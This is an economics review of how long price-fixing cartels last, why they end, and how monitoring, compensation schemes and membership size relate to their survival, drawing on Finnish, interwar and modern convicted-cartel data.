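Peter Ormosi's *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) borrows a method that ecologists use to study wildlife. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many turn up in a new catch. Ormosi treated companies convicted by the European Commission as marked animals and looked at how often the Commission caught them again. His estimates of the detection rate from 1985 to 2009 were mostly between 10 and 20 per cent, and he concluded that the authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms that join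 cartels. But a firm that is never caught again may have closed, stopped colluding or become better at hiding, and the method cannot separate these cases. García-Verdugo and colleagues therefore treat his estimates as upper limits too.

### Cartels that nobody had to catch

Legal cartels offer a check on figures from caught cartels, because they did not need to hide and their records do not depend on prosecutors. The Japanese export cartels lasted ten years on average, longer than the convicted cartels in most samples. The American export associations that Dick studied lasted about as long as convicted cartels, though some of them may not have been cartels. Associations that sold their members' goods through a joint agency had a median life of about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many in the second group were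 not fixing prices, and so had less to quarrel about.

The most thorough check comes from Finland, where cartels became illegal only in 1993. From the late 1950s the government kept a public register of them, which eventually listed more than 900. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) used the files on 135 nationwide manufacturing cartels to trace 193 industries from 1951 to 1990. Most of these cartels were real, with about 71 per cent fixing prices and 46 per cent dividing up the market.

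The register had large gaps. Officials did not check regularly on registered cartels, some cartels never registered, and others stayed on the list for years after they had ended. Hyytinen and colleagues therefore classed an industry as having a cartel in a given year only where the file contained good evidence of one, such as a letter or a change to the contract. They classed a year as having no cartel where the file showed that none was active, and marked all other years, about 81 per cent of the total, as unknown.

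They handled these gaps with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for tracking something researchers observe only some of the time. They assumed that each industry either has a cartel or does not, and that the files are never wrong but often don't show which. They then estimated together how often industries gain or lose cartels and how often the files show whether an industry has one.

A simplified version uses only the years that follow a year in which it is known whether the industry had a cartel. Let s be the chance that a cartel survives into the next year, and f the chance that an industry without a cartel forms one. Let p be the chance that the files show a cartel when there is one, and q the chance that they show there is no cartel when there is none.

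| Known state one year | Recorded state the next | Share of cases | Must equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | Cartel | 63.2% | s × p |
| Cartel | No cartel | 11.2% | (1 − s) × q |
| No cartel | Cartel | 19.4% | f × p |
| No cartel | No cartel | 59.5% | (1 − f) × q |

In the remaining cases, the next year is unknown. Solving the four equations for the four unknowns gives s as 86 per cent, f as 26 per cent, p as 73 per cent and q as 81 per cent. An 86 per cent chance of surviving each year means an average life of about seven years.

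The full model uses all the years and lets the probabilities change with economic growth, the law and the type of product. It gives an average survival rate of 88 per cent, which implies a life of 8.5 years. This estimate is not very precise, because a small change in the survival rate greatly changes the average life. A version that allows only for the passage of time gives 94 per cent, or about 18 years. Across the other versions that treat all industries as one group, the implied life ranges from under seven years to about 26.

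Harrington and Wei cited an early draft of the Finnish study with an annual risk of ending of only 4 per cent, and noted how far this was below their own 17. The published 12 per cent makes the contrast much smaller. It also falls within the range for other legal cartels:

| Cartels | Legal? | Annual risk of ending |
|---|---|---|
| International contracts, 1920–39 (Suslow) | Yes | 5% |
| Japanese export cartels (Jacquemin and colleagues) | Yes | 10% |
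| American export associations (Dick) | Yes | 12% |
| Finnish manufacturing (Hyytinen and colleagues) | Yes | 12% |
| International, convicted since 1990 (Levenstein and Suslow) | No | 12% |
| American price-fixing, begun 1960–85 (Harrington and Wei) | No | 17% |

The Japanese figure is one divided by the ten-year average, which gives the annual risk only if that risk is constant. The figures for illegal cartels include cartels that the authorities ended. If American price-fixing cartels had collapsed by themselves at the Finnish rate of 12 per cent a year, the authorities would have needed to discover only about 6 per cent a year to bring the total to 17 per cent. They would then have caught roughly a third of all cartels. But this calculation holds only if legal and illegal cartels are equally likely to collapse.

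### What legality changes besides visibility

Members of a legal cartel can meet openly, share sales figures and fine one another. Among the 71 Finnish cartels whose contracts Hyytinen and colleagues could examine in detail, 30 per cent had clauses on monitoring and 18 per cent on fines. Several contracts sent disputes to the Finnish Chamber of Commerce. Connor notes that some cartels elsewhere published their contracts, which a national court might enforce. But legal cartels mostly had to police themselves. Hyytinen and colleagues know of only one Finnish lawsuit over a cartel contract, in the early 1980s. The court awarded damages, and the case became the main reason for a stricter law in 1988.

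Some governments also helped, as Japan's did with its export cartels. Finnish price regulators encouraged the firms in an industry to apply for price increases together, and trade negotiations with the Soviet Union regularly brought exporters together. An illegal cartel gets no such help, so it may well collapse sooner. If so, the authorities would have caught fewer than 6 per cent of American price-fixing cartels a year.

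But a ban also changes which cartels form. Firms that expect small profits or an early collapse have little reason to risk a fine, so the cartels that form despite a ban may be sturdier than average. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, used legal cartels to approximate what would happen without enforcement, and estimated that enforcement deters about two-thirds of the harm cartels could do. If so, a large group of potential cartels appears only in the legal samples. Bos, Davies and Ormosi, in *The deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, warn that much of what economists believe about cartels could be wrong if this group differs systematically from the detected ones. Comparing legal and illegal cartels therefore mixes at least two effects that work in opposite directions, and nobody has separated them.

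### All cartels, and attempts that never became cartels

Cartels that get under way probably last about five to eight years on average. Prosecutors did not choose the samples of legal cartels, and the cartels in them were no more likely to end in a given year than convicted cartels. This makes it unlikely that cartels look durable only because the authorities miss the fragile ones. The upper end is less certain, as the Finnish estimates show, and a few very stable, well-hidden cartels could raise the true average considerably.

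We know much less about attempts that never became cartels. Prosecutors rarely hear of them, and the Finnish register lists only agreements that firms made. Counting failed attempts could greatly shorten the average. If one attempt failed within weeks for every cartel that lasted six years, the average life of all attempts would be about three years. If nine failed for every one that succeeded, it would be just over seven months. The published averages are compatible with either case, so we cannot infer from them how likely a proposed agreement is to get started.

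## What most often brings a cartel to an end?

If cartels end because members give in to the temptation Stigler described, cheating should be the most common cause. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow compared earlier researchers' lists of causes and added their own list, based on their 19 industry case studies. They later classified how the 81 international cartels convicted since 1990 ended.

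| Sample | Endings or episodes | Cheating or disagreement | Outside competition or substitute products | War and other outside shocks | Antitrust action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, smaller sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% | – |
| Eckbo, larger sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% | counted under shocks |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 15% | 42% | 18% |
| Case studies | 50 | bargaining about 25%, cheating under 10% | just over a third | 15% | just over 10% |
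| Convicted since 1990 | 81 | cheating 7% | 9% | – | 60%, plus 21% through leniency |

The most common cause of a cartel's end depends on the sample. It is internal conflict in both of Eckbo's samples, outside shocks in Griffin's and Suslow's, entry (the arrival or growth of outside producers) in the case studies, and action by the authorities among modern cartels. The older samples overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Eckbo and Griffin both studied sugar over roughly the same thirty years, but according to Levenstein and Suslow, their dates for when the industry's many cartels began and ended differ considerably.

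### How the counting shapes the answer

The older lists put cheating and disagreement together, although cheating is secret and a member in a bargaining breakdown openly rejects the terms. Levenstein and Suslow could separate the two only in the case studies. There, bargaining problems affected virtually every cartel and ended about a quarter of the episodes, while cheating ended three of the fifty. If the same was true of Eckbo's cartels, most of his "internal conflict" was open disagreement. But scholars prefer to study successful cartels, which also leave more records, so if cheating mostly destroys cartels in their first months, the case studies will miss much of it.

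Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether cheating or disagreement ended a cartel. The refusal that ended the aluminium phosphide cartel sounds like a disagreement, and Levenstein and Suslow described it that way in 2006. In 2010, they listed it among the six cartels ended by cheating, because one producer had charged much less than the target price. With only six cases in the category, moving one changes its share noticeably.

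Entry and bargaining also overlap. In the case studies, Levenstein and Suslow class a cartel's end as a bargaining problem if the members invited a new producer to join and then could not agree on how to divide the market, even though the newcomer created the need to bargain. They blame entry only if the members fought the newcomer, for example with a price war. The one-third of episodes that they attribute to entry therefore leaves out some cartels that entry helped to end.

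Griffin's figure for outside shocks is too high because his category combines wars, antitrust cases and other government actions with reorganisations of the cartel itself, some of which probably followed disputes between members. The table gives 50 per cent for the whole category, but the Second World War ended 12 of his 54 cartels, or 22 per cent.

War can also end a cartel by making it safe to break the agreement. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German bromine producers. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and Dow began selling in their regions. A researcher could reasonably record the cause of this ending as either war or a breach of the agreement.

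Researchers also differ in how many causes they allow for each ending. Griffin sometimes gave more than one for the same cartel, so his percentages add up to well over 100. Eckbo classified each ending by asking whether the cause lay in the market or in politics, then whether a market cause came from outside the cartel, and then whether an outside cause was extra supply from non-members. For the modern cartels, Levenstein and Suslow chose the single factor that mattered most in the final breakup. The vitamin B2 cartel suffered from cheating, but they attributed its end to growing exports from China. They found many other cartels in which members cheated occasionally or throughout without ending the agreement, so a list of main causes is a poor guide to how common cheating was.

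The law explains most of the remaining contrast. Connor observes that when price-fixing was legal in most places, cartels mostly ended because of wars and disputes over market shares, rather than raids by the authorities. The modern sample contains only cartels that the authorities eventually convicted, so enforcement unsurprisingly dominates the list.

If we exclude endings caused by war, antitrust action or leniency, the samples are much more alike. Conflict among members and competition from outside then seem roughly equally important, with conflict somewhat ahead in the older samples. Among the remaining endings with a known cause, cheating and disagreement account for 59 to 63 per cent in Eckbo's and Suslow's samples, and outside competition or substitutes account for the rest. The split is about even in Griffin's sample and in the case studies. Among the modern cartels, the ratio of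 conflict to competition is six to seven, though that list has no separate heading for bargaining breakdowns.

### The annual risk from each cause

The shares of endings due to each cause must add up to 100 per cent, so if the authorities catch more cartels, the share due to cheating will fall even if members cheat as much as before. Calculating the annual risk of ending from each cause separately avoids this problem. The modern sample provides 654 cartel-years for this, and Suslow's interwar contracts provide roughly 589.

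| Cause of ending | Interwar contracts: number | Annual risk | Convicted since 1990: number | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (interwar figure includes disagreement) | 17 | 2.9% | 6 | 0.9% |
| Outside competition | 11 | 1.9% | 7 | 1.1% |
| A member's application for leniency | – | – | 17 | 2.6% |
| Antitrust action | 13 | 2.2% | 49 | 7.5% |
| War | 30 | 5.1% | – | – |
| Unknown | – | – | 2 | 0.3% |
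| All causes | 71 | 12.1% | 81 | 12.4% |

The interwar numbers are Levenstein and Suslow's percentages converted back into numbers of cartels. By their account, the Second World War did not cut short 28 of the contracts. Cheating and disagreement ended 17 contracts and entry ended 11, which also makes 28. Of the other 43, outside shocks ended 30 and 13 ended with an antitrust indictment. So the 28 seem to be the contracts that members or competitors brought down, and the war does not seem to have interrupted all of the other 43. The annual risk of 4.8 per cent excludes both war and antitrust. Adding the 13 indictments would raise it to 7 per cent.

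Among the modern cartels, 32 endings count as natural deaths if the two unknown cases are included, an annual risk of 4.9 per cent. This is almost the same as the interwar figure, but more than half of the modern natural deaths are leniency applications, which no interwar cartel could have made. Without them, the modern figure is 2.3 per cent, so the similar totals don't show that cartels left alone by governments have ended at the same rate for a century.

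Whether to count a cartel that ended with a leniency application as ended by the authorities depends on what would have happened without leniency. Levenstein and Suslow argue that a firm confesses when staying in the cartel is no longer profitable, so that the authorities become "the instrument of the defecting firm". In March 2005 the oil company Shell applied for leniency over a wax cartel, a month after the members had met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. That cartel might well have ended anyway. Other applicants may have confessed to a profitable cartel because they feared that another member would do so first. Without the leniency programme, their cartels might have lasted for years.

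The same doubt applies to some of the 49 antitrust deaths. In 13 of them, the authorities learned of the cartel while investigating another one, often because a firm already in trouble offered evidence in return for a lighter penalty. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, facing charges over vitamins, told investigators about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, another chemical. Levenstein and Suslow attribute this choice to profit. Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market. Counting all 13 endings as natural deaths would raise the annual risk of natural death to 6.9 per cent and lower that of antitrust death to 5.5 per cent.

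Of the other cartels ended by antitrust action, seven ended after customers complained and 29 after information came from other sources, including whistleblowers. A complaint from an outside competitor also ended one cartel. The makers of pre-insulated pipes had tried to drive Powerpipe, a Swedish rival, out of business, and Powerpipe complained to the European Commission.

These calculations assume that each risk is constant, regardless of the cartel's age or the year. That assumption makes little sense for war, since a single event ended 30 contracts at about the same time. It is also doubtful for antitrust action, because enforcement against international cartels became much tougher in the mid-1990s. The two totals, 12.1 and 12.4 per cent, are probably close only by coincidence.

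Another problem with the modern figures is that they make all the risks look lower than they were. Levenstein and Suslow included only cartels that were still active in 1990 or later, but they counted each one's life from its first known agreement. The organic peroxides cartel contributes some 19 years from before 1990, while a similar cartel that collapsed in 1980 would not be in the sample. These early years add to the total of cartel-years without any possibility of an ending.

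### Why convicted cartels understate natural death

Samples of convicted cartels understate how often cartels end by collapsing, because a cartel that collapses enters the sample only if someone discovers it afterwards. Harrington and Wei's model shows how large the effect can be. If there are 1,000 cartels and the yearly chances of collapse, of discovery while active and of discovery after collapse are all 10 per cent, 100 cartels collapse in the first year and the authorities catch 90 of the remaining 900. They later uncover 10 of the 100 that collapsed. Collapse therefore causes 53 per cent of all endings (100 of 190) but only 10 per cent of those that lead to a conviction (10 of 100).

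The same reasoning gives a rough correction for the 81 modern cartels, assuming that all cartels face the same constant risks. If every leniency application counts as discovery, 15 of the 81 collapsed without the authorities' help.

| Share of collapsed cartels later discovered | Annual risk of collapse | Annual risk of discovery while active |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3% | 10.1% |
| One in four | 5.9% | 6.5% |
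| One in ten | 8.6% | 3.8% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If the authorities uncover only a tenth of the cartels that collapse on their own, most cartels end that way, even though four-fifths of those in the sample ended through enforcement or leniency.

Hellwig and Hüschelrath found that natural death played a much larger role in European cases, where about half of the cartels had ended before detection. The average lifetimes they report imply that their 113 cartels operated for about 820 years in total, which gives an annual risk of 6.8 per cent for natural death and 7.0 per cent for detection.

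These figures differ from Levenstein and Suslow's partly because the definitions differ. Hellwig and Hüschelrath asked whether a cartel was still running when the Commission found it, so they count a leniency application that exposes an active cartel as detection, while Levenstein and Suslow count it as natural death. Hellwig and Hüschelrath also did not record what ended the 56 cartels that died naturally. Some of these may have ended because members feared an investigation, for instance after a raid in a neighbouring industry, and the European data would still class them as natural deaths.

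Hellwig and Hüschelrath also report that detection accounts for a growing share of recent endings, which they take as evidence that the Commission has become more active. Delays in discovery could produce the same trend. Cartels that ended by themselves typically went undiscovered for one to two years afterward, and investigations then took about four. A cartel that collapsed in 2011 might not have received a decision until 2017, after the data end, while one that the Commission caught operating in 2011 could have received its decision in time. The data are therefore missing more of the cartels that ended by themselves in the most recent years than in earlier ones.

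Researchers can also ask which conditions make an ending more likely, without choosing one cause for each cartel. De (2010), in *Analysis of Cartel Duration*, did this for cartels that the European Commission convicted between 1990 and 2008, using a model that treats different ways of ending as competing risks. De found that outside disturbances and changes in a cartel's own structure were crucial in ending cartels, and that better organisation helped members enforce their agreement. Cartels were also more fragile when a leniency programme was in operation. Suslow had likewise found that interwar contracts were shorter in more uncertain conditions, but in that study a cartel's organisation mattered much less. Both results fit the case of wax or methionine, where a confession or a raid came after the agreement had run into trouble.

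### When a single member leaves

All these counts record the end of whole cartels, but a single firm can leave while the others carry on. Researchers differ in how they treat such changes in membership. Suslow counted a major restructuring as the end of one contract and the beginning of another, whether the cartel was regrouping immediately after losing a major producer or bringing in an important new member. The arrival or departure of a minor participant counted only if it led the others to change the terms.

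Levenstein and Suslow apply a looser standard to their modern sample, in which a cartel survives if members leave but the rest continue. The interwar risk of 4.8 per cent therefore partly reflects renegotiation, and the risk that all cooperation in an industry would stop was presumably lower. The interwar figure is also less comparable with the modern 4.9 per cent, because the two measure somewhat different events.

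The choice of which cause to assign matters most when a large member leaves. If a small producer leaves, the others may lose a few customers and keep their prices. If one of the two or three largest leaves, it becomes a powerful outside competitor, and the remaining members must either win it back or accept lower prices. A researcher might then attribute the cartel's end to disagreement, because the member left, or to outside competition, because its later sales made the agreement worthless.

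## How much does cheating matter, and how do lasting cartels contain it?

Cheating ended fewer than one in ten of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's modern sample and case studies, although members of many others also cheated. The temptation Stigler described was evidently real, but something kept it from destroying those cartels.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, proposed that the threat of price wars can keep cartel members from cheating. Each firm in their model knows its own output and the market price but not its rivals' output, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether demand was weak or a rival sold too much. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, then for a fixed period they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, before going back to colluding. A firm that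 overproduces makes a price war more likely, and if the war is costly enough, that risk outweighs the extra profit. In this model nobody ever cheats, and every price war starts because demand was weak. The firms know this but fight anyway, because the threat would not deter cheating if they let low prices pass. An industry that alternates between high prices and price wars may therefore have a single working cartel, though Stigler's followers would see a series of failed ones.

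Nearly all of the 81 modern cartels could threaten retaliation, but only 19 per cent are known to have carried it out. Members may instead ignore a violation or match it, as refiners mostly did in the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners between the world wars. The refiners met every week, and a firm accused of cheating could try to prove its innocence to the others. Some did cheat, and they found new ways to do so as the rules grew tighter. But David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, whose research Levenstein and Suslow summarise, found that outside the South these violations never led to a return to full competition. Matching a secret discount stops the cheat from winning more customers and costs far less than cutting prices for everyone.

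Other industries also avoided all-out price wars. When demand for American steel fell unexpectedly in the 1930s, producers competed somewhat harder for a while, but prices did not collapse. Bromine producers usually settled violations of their international agreement with a negotiated payment.

The cartel of pre-insulated pipe makers survived a price war. The war began when one member, Løgstør, refused the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. Prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, and for some time the producers met only in groups of two or three. This resembles the pattern that Green and Porter described, but it started with an open quarrel over terms rather than an unexplained fall in price.

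Part of the mismatch comes from the model's assumptions. Green and Porter assumed that firms cannot divide the market between them or single out a suspect for punishment. But four-fifths of the modern international cartels divided up regions, customers or market shares. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) add that in many markets firms know each other's sales but not each other's prices, the reverse of what the model assumes and closer to what Stigler had in mind.

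### Finding out who sold what

A price war hurts every member, and members need one only if they cannot tell cheating from bad luck. Most lasting cartels focus on telling the two apart. About 79 per cent of the 81 international cartels exchanged information on sales, production or prices so that members could check on one another.

Some cartels checked compliance themselves. Producers of industrial copper tubes set target prices every autumn and met again in spring to compare them with what had happened in the market. They also appointed a leader for each territory, who kept track of visits to customers and told the others how contracts were developing. The pipe makers had their auditors certify each firm's total annual sales and exchanged the certificates.

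Other cartels paid an outsider to run their information exchanges. Fides, a trust company in Zurich, did this for several cartels in Europe. Most members of the cartonboard cartel sent it regular reports, some of them weekly, on their orders, production, sales and use of capacity. Fides added up the figures and sent back the totals, which each firm could compare with its own sales to work out its market share. If a firm's sales fall by a tenth and the total does too, demand is weak. If the total holds steady, rivals have taken the business. The firm still doesn't know which rival took it, but it has much less of the uncertainty that causes price wars in Green and Porter's model.

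Dividing the market by territory makes checking even easier. Takeda was the only member of the vitamin B2 cartel that produced the vitamin in Japan, so Hoffmann-La Roche, the market leader, could monitor Takeda by reading the Japanese government's export statistics.

When cartels were legal, some sold everything through a joint agency, which left members no prices of their own to cut. Seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies had such an agency, and most of the seven had relatively successful cartels. Dick also linked a single sales agent to a lower risk of failure among American export associations, although the associations with one had a shorter median life. None of the 81 modern cartels used a joint agency, presumably because the authorities would soon have noticed it.

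### Settling up

Even an honest member will sometimes sell more than its quota, because nobody can predict exactly what customers will order. A third of the modern international cartels agreed in advance on a way to correct for this. Usually, a member that had sold too much bought product from members that had sold too little.

In the vitamin A cartel, a producer running ahead of its quota was supposed to slow its sales so the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from them to make up their shortfall. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives nicknamed "the masters" set the broad terms, and "the sherpas" below them ran the cartel from day to day. Members shared sales figures every month and added them up at the end of the year. A company that had exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had fallen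 short.

An invented example shows why this removes the reason to cheat. Two firms have quotas of 50 tonnes each. The agreed price is €100 a tonne, and production costs €60 a tonne. One firm sells 60 tonnes and the other sells 40, so the first makes €400 more than it would have by keeping to its quota. It must then buy 10 tonnes from the second firm at €100 a tonne instead of making them itself for €60. This transfers the extra €400 to the second firm, leaving each with the profit it would have made by selling 50 tonnes. If the first firm cut its price to win the extra sales, it ends up worse off than if it had kept to its quota.

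The correction is the same whether the first firm cheated or was lucky, so the two firms never have to establish which. They also do not have to agree on how much profit the second firm lost. Modern cartels prefer purchases to cash because direct payments leave a paper trail.

### What the survival data show

Levenstein and Suslow examined these arrangements in their sample of 81 international cartels. They distinguished compensation, in which the firm that oversold cooperates, from punishment, which the other members inflict after a violation. The table gives the hazard ratios for natural and antitrust death, with the other features in the model held constant.

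| Feature | Share of cartels | Natural death | Antitrust death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 33% | 0.14 | not estimated |
| Active trade association | 31% | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Actual punishment | 19% | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Division of the market | 80% | 0.59 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Monitoring | 79% | no significant effect | not estimated |

Cartels with a compensation scheme faced about one-seventh the risk of natural death that similar cartels without one faced. An active trade association cut the risk by more than three-quarters. Cartels that had punished a member faced about four times the risk of those that had not.

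Nearly all cartels that needed monitoring probably had it, which may explain why it had no visible effect on how long they lasted, despite the effort members put into it. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that the few without it were in markets where members could already see what their rivals were doing. Comparing the two groups therefore does not show what would happen if a typical cartel stopped monitoring. There is also some evidence that monitoring helps a cartel achieve its aims, whether or not it helps the cartel last. Jason Taylor found that, among the agreements the American government allowed under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, those with explicit monitoring and quotas reduced output more.

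A trade association makes a cartel less likely to collapse on its own, because it gives members a place to talk and someone to mediate their disputes. But antitrust authorities are also more likely to end the cartel, because the association makes it more visible and leaves written evidence. Punishing cheaters with a price war has the opposite effects. It strains the cartel but looks like competition from outside, so Levenstein and Suslow suspect that customers complain less and investigators look elsewhere.

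Whether an association lengthens a cartel's life therefore depends on which danger is greater. The sample's averages suggest that a cartel without an association had a yearly risk of roughly 6.5 per cent for natural death and 5 per cent for antitrust death. Applying the two ratios gives about 1.4 and 12.6 per cent for a cartel with one. The total risk rises from 11.5 to 14 per cent, so the added antitrust risk outweighs the gain in stability. An association would lengthen the cartel's life only if the risk of natural death was at least about twice the risk of antitrust death. A legal cartel would gain the stability without the antitrust risk. None of the associations that took part in these cartels was American, and Levenstein and Suslow infer that American associations have learned to stay out of price-fixing.

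### Does the machinery keep cartels alive?

The ratios for natural death come from only 32 endings, which is very few for a model with seven features. The test statistics imply wide 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation, 0.06 to 0.8 for trade associations and 1.2 to 14 for punishment. In other versions of the model, the first two ratios hardly change, but the ratio for punishment falls to between 2.5 and 3.6 and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

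The result for compensation depends on a handful of cases. If cartels with a scheme account for somewhat over a third of the cartel-years, a ratio of 0.14 means that only two or three of the 32 natural deaths happened among them. More than half of the 32 were also leniency applications, which are a different kind of defection from secret price-cutting. So the ratio suggests that cartels with a scheme held together better in general, but it is weak evidence about cheating in particular.

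Stable cartels may also be more likely to adopt compensation schemes in the first place. Firms that trust one another will find it easier to agree on a scheme, and they might have stayed together without it. The records do not show when a scheme began, which makes it harder to tell whether it helped the cartel last.

For punishment, the same flaw in the records has the opposite effect. A cartel that lasts longer has more years to punish violations, which should make cartels that punish look durable, yet they look fragile. The most likely reason is that deep disagreements lead to both punishment and collapse. Levenstein and Suslow note that punishment often followed quarrels about what the terms should be. The ratio of 4.11 therefore does not show that a cartel would last longer if it left violations unpunished. It does not refute Green and Porter either, because their theory is about the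 threat of punishment, and there were hardly any cartels without that threat to compare with the rest.

Fragile cartels might also need information exchange and compensation more, which would make these arrangements look less useful than they are. Zhou (2012) tried to correct for this in *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, which covers 135 cartels in European Commission decisions from 1980 to 2011. In 41 per cent of them, members reported their sales, prices, market shares or customers to one another and made transfers based on the reports. In a simple comparison, these cartels were about as likely to end in a given year as the others. De had also found no sign that transfers prolonged European cartels. Both results are hard to reconcile with the ratio of 0.14, even though many of the 81 international cartels were also European cases.

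To separate cause from effect, Zhou uses the number of national languages among a cartel's members, on the assumption that it influences whether the cartel adopts this system but does not otherwise affect how long the cartel lasts. Senior executives negotiate the main agreement, but the sales figures are usually exchanged by lower-level managers, who are less likely to speak several languages. Zhou first predicted from languages and market conditions whether each cartel would use the system, then used the difference between this prediction and what the cartel actually did to correct the survival estimate for hidden differences between cartels.

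After this correction, the system appears to cut the risk of ending to somewhere between an eighth and a fortieth of what it would otherwise be. That is too large to take at face value. A cruder calculation from Zhou's averages shows where such a large effect comes from:

| Languages among members | Cartels | Used the system | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 92 | 45% | 109 months |
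| Three or more | 43 | 35% | 70 months |

If languages affect survival only through the system, a ten-percentage-point difference in its use has to explain a gap of about 40 months in average cartel life. The system would then have to add about 400 months, or 33 years, to the life of a cartel that adopted it.

It is more likely that having several languages also makes it harder to bargain or build trust. Zhou allowed for the number of nationalities and some cultural differences, and the result changed little, but these are rough measures of how well people get on. Languages also predict use of the system only weakly, and in most versions of the first step the link is not significant at the 5 per cent level. When Zhou reweighted the data to allow for undetected cartels, the estimated effect grew to a roughly 3,700-fold cut in the risk of ending, which suggests that the method is not working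 well on these data. The study gives good reason to distrust simple comparisons, but it does not provide a usable estimate of how much the system helps.

Evidence from legal cartels is consistent with the ratio of 0.14. Suslow found that interwar contracts lasted longer when members had agreed to penalties on themselves. This result does not depend on which cartels prosecutors caught, though cohesive groups may again have been more willing to accept such terms. Compensation probably helps cartels survive, but how much it helps is very uncertain.

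### Cartels that failed to contain it

The aluminium phosphide cartel ended after eleven months, too soon for a yearly settlement like those in vitamin A and citric acid. Such settlements can deal with a member that drifts over its quota, but they do little about one that ignores the agreed price almost from the start.

Nineteenth-century American railroads had more time and still struggled to keep their cartels going. They formed pools, in which competing lines agreed on rates and shared out the traffic. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, the Midwestern railroads had three cartel episodes from 1879 onwards, lasting 1.7 years on average. Grain brokers learned to store grain in Chicago and wait for the rate agreement to break down again. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued that the pools failed because nobody could stop members from cheating, although later research disputes this. Some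 writers attribute the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to the railroads' repeated failure to maintain their own agreements.

However, one of the five cartel episodes among railroads that carried oil lasted 30 years. In that business, large customers took part in the cartel. In return for a share of the gains, such customers can supply information and punish violations in ways that the members cannot manage alone.

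Cheating can also bring down a cartel that has worked for years. Harrington, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2015), in *The discontent cartel member and cartel collapse*, studied the German cement cartel, which ran from 1991 to 2002. One member, Readymix, cheated systematically and eventually caused the cartel to collapse. They trace the collapse to the common practice of freezing market shares when a cartel forms. A firm that wants to grow can then sell more only if the market grows or it takes customers from firms outside the cartel. Such a firm may join for the higher prices and become dissatisfied later.

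Harrington and colleagues built a model to show that such a firm could sensibly join first and cheat later. In a simplified example, a firm has a quota of 10 units per period but can make 22, which its rivals don't know. It values each period's profit half as much as the previous period's. If it cheats, it sells 22 units at just under the cartel price, after which the cartel collapses and nobody makes any more profit.

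- Keeping its quota forever is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which adds up to the profit on 20 units. Cheating now is worth 22, so without any hope of growth the firm would cheat at once.
- Suppose there is an even chance that demand will rise by half next period and then stay there. The firm's quota would become 15 units, and keeping it would be worth 30.
- If the firm waits to find out, it earns 10 now, and next period it has an even chance of a position worth 30 or one worth 22. At half value, that average of 26 is worth 13 today, for a total of 23. Waiting is better than cheating now.

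The firm therefore cooperates at first. It stays in the cartel if demand grows; otherwise it cheats and the cartel ends. Its rivals cannot predict the cheating, because a member content with the cartel would have behaved the same way until then.

The cartel in lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, had a similar problem, but its dissatisfied member complained openly. The other producers gave Sewon a quota of 33,500 tonnes for 1992, raised it to 37,000 for 1994 and proposed 39,000 for 1995. Sewon was expanding its capacity and wanted 50,000 tonnes and a fifth of the market. When the others refused, it said it would stop cooperating on quantities but could still cooperate on prices. A researcher would probably call this a bargaining breakdown and the cement case cheating, although both firms may have wanted the same thing. A compensation scheme cannot satisfy such a member, because it takes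 away the extra sales the firm wants.

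## Do cartels with fewer members last longer?

The records of real cartels give only weak evidence that cartels with fewer members last longer, though there are reasons to expect that they should. One dissatisfied member can end a cartel, as Readymix did in German cement, and a large cartel is more likely to contain one. With more members, the standard condition for keeping an agreement is also harder to meet, and each member has more rivals to watch.

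In the American prosecutions Posner studied, large cartels had, if anything, lasted longer by the time the government filed its complaint. Levenstein and Suslow report that 52 per cent of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members had lasted six years or more by then, compared with 64 per cent of the 28 larger ones. With so few large cartels, a gap at least that big, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in four. Dick also found that American export associations lasted longer when they had more members.

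The 81 international cartels had between two and 35 members. Levenstein and Suslow estimate that each additional member multiplied the annual risk of natural death by 0.94 and the risk of antitrust death by 1.03. Both differences from 1 could be due to chance, and dividing the cartels into small and large ones didn't change the result. But the sample is too small to rule out an effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for natural death runs from about 0.83 to 1.06 per member, so the effect of five extra members could be anything from a 60 per cent cut in the risk to a 36 per cent increase.

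Polemis found that having more members went with shorter lives at the bottom of the range of durations, up to about a year and a half, and with longer lives almost everywhere above that. On average, a cartel with twice as many members lasted about 17 per cent longer. (Polemis gives 25 per cent for each additional firm, but the model uses logarithms of both membership and duration, so its coefficient of 0.223 relates percentage changes.) The link with shorter lives rests mainly on the shortest-lived tenth of the sample, about 18 cartels. The link with longer lives may arise partly because a cartel that lasts for decades has more time to recruit members.

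Levenstein and Suslow's case studies are just as mixed:

| Cartel | Members | Average length of an episode (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, American Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 |
| Rayon | 2 | 8 |
| American parcel post | 5 | 28.5 |
| South African cement | 4 | 40 |
| Railroads, American South | 15 | 5 |
| Electrical equipment | 40 | 8 |
| Swedish beer | 23–193 | 29 |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 |
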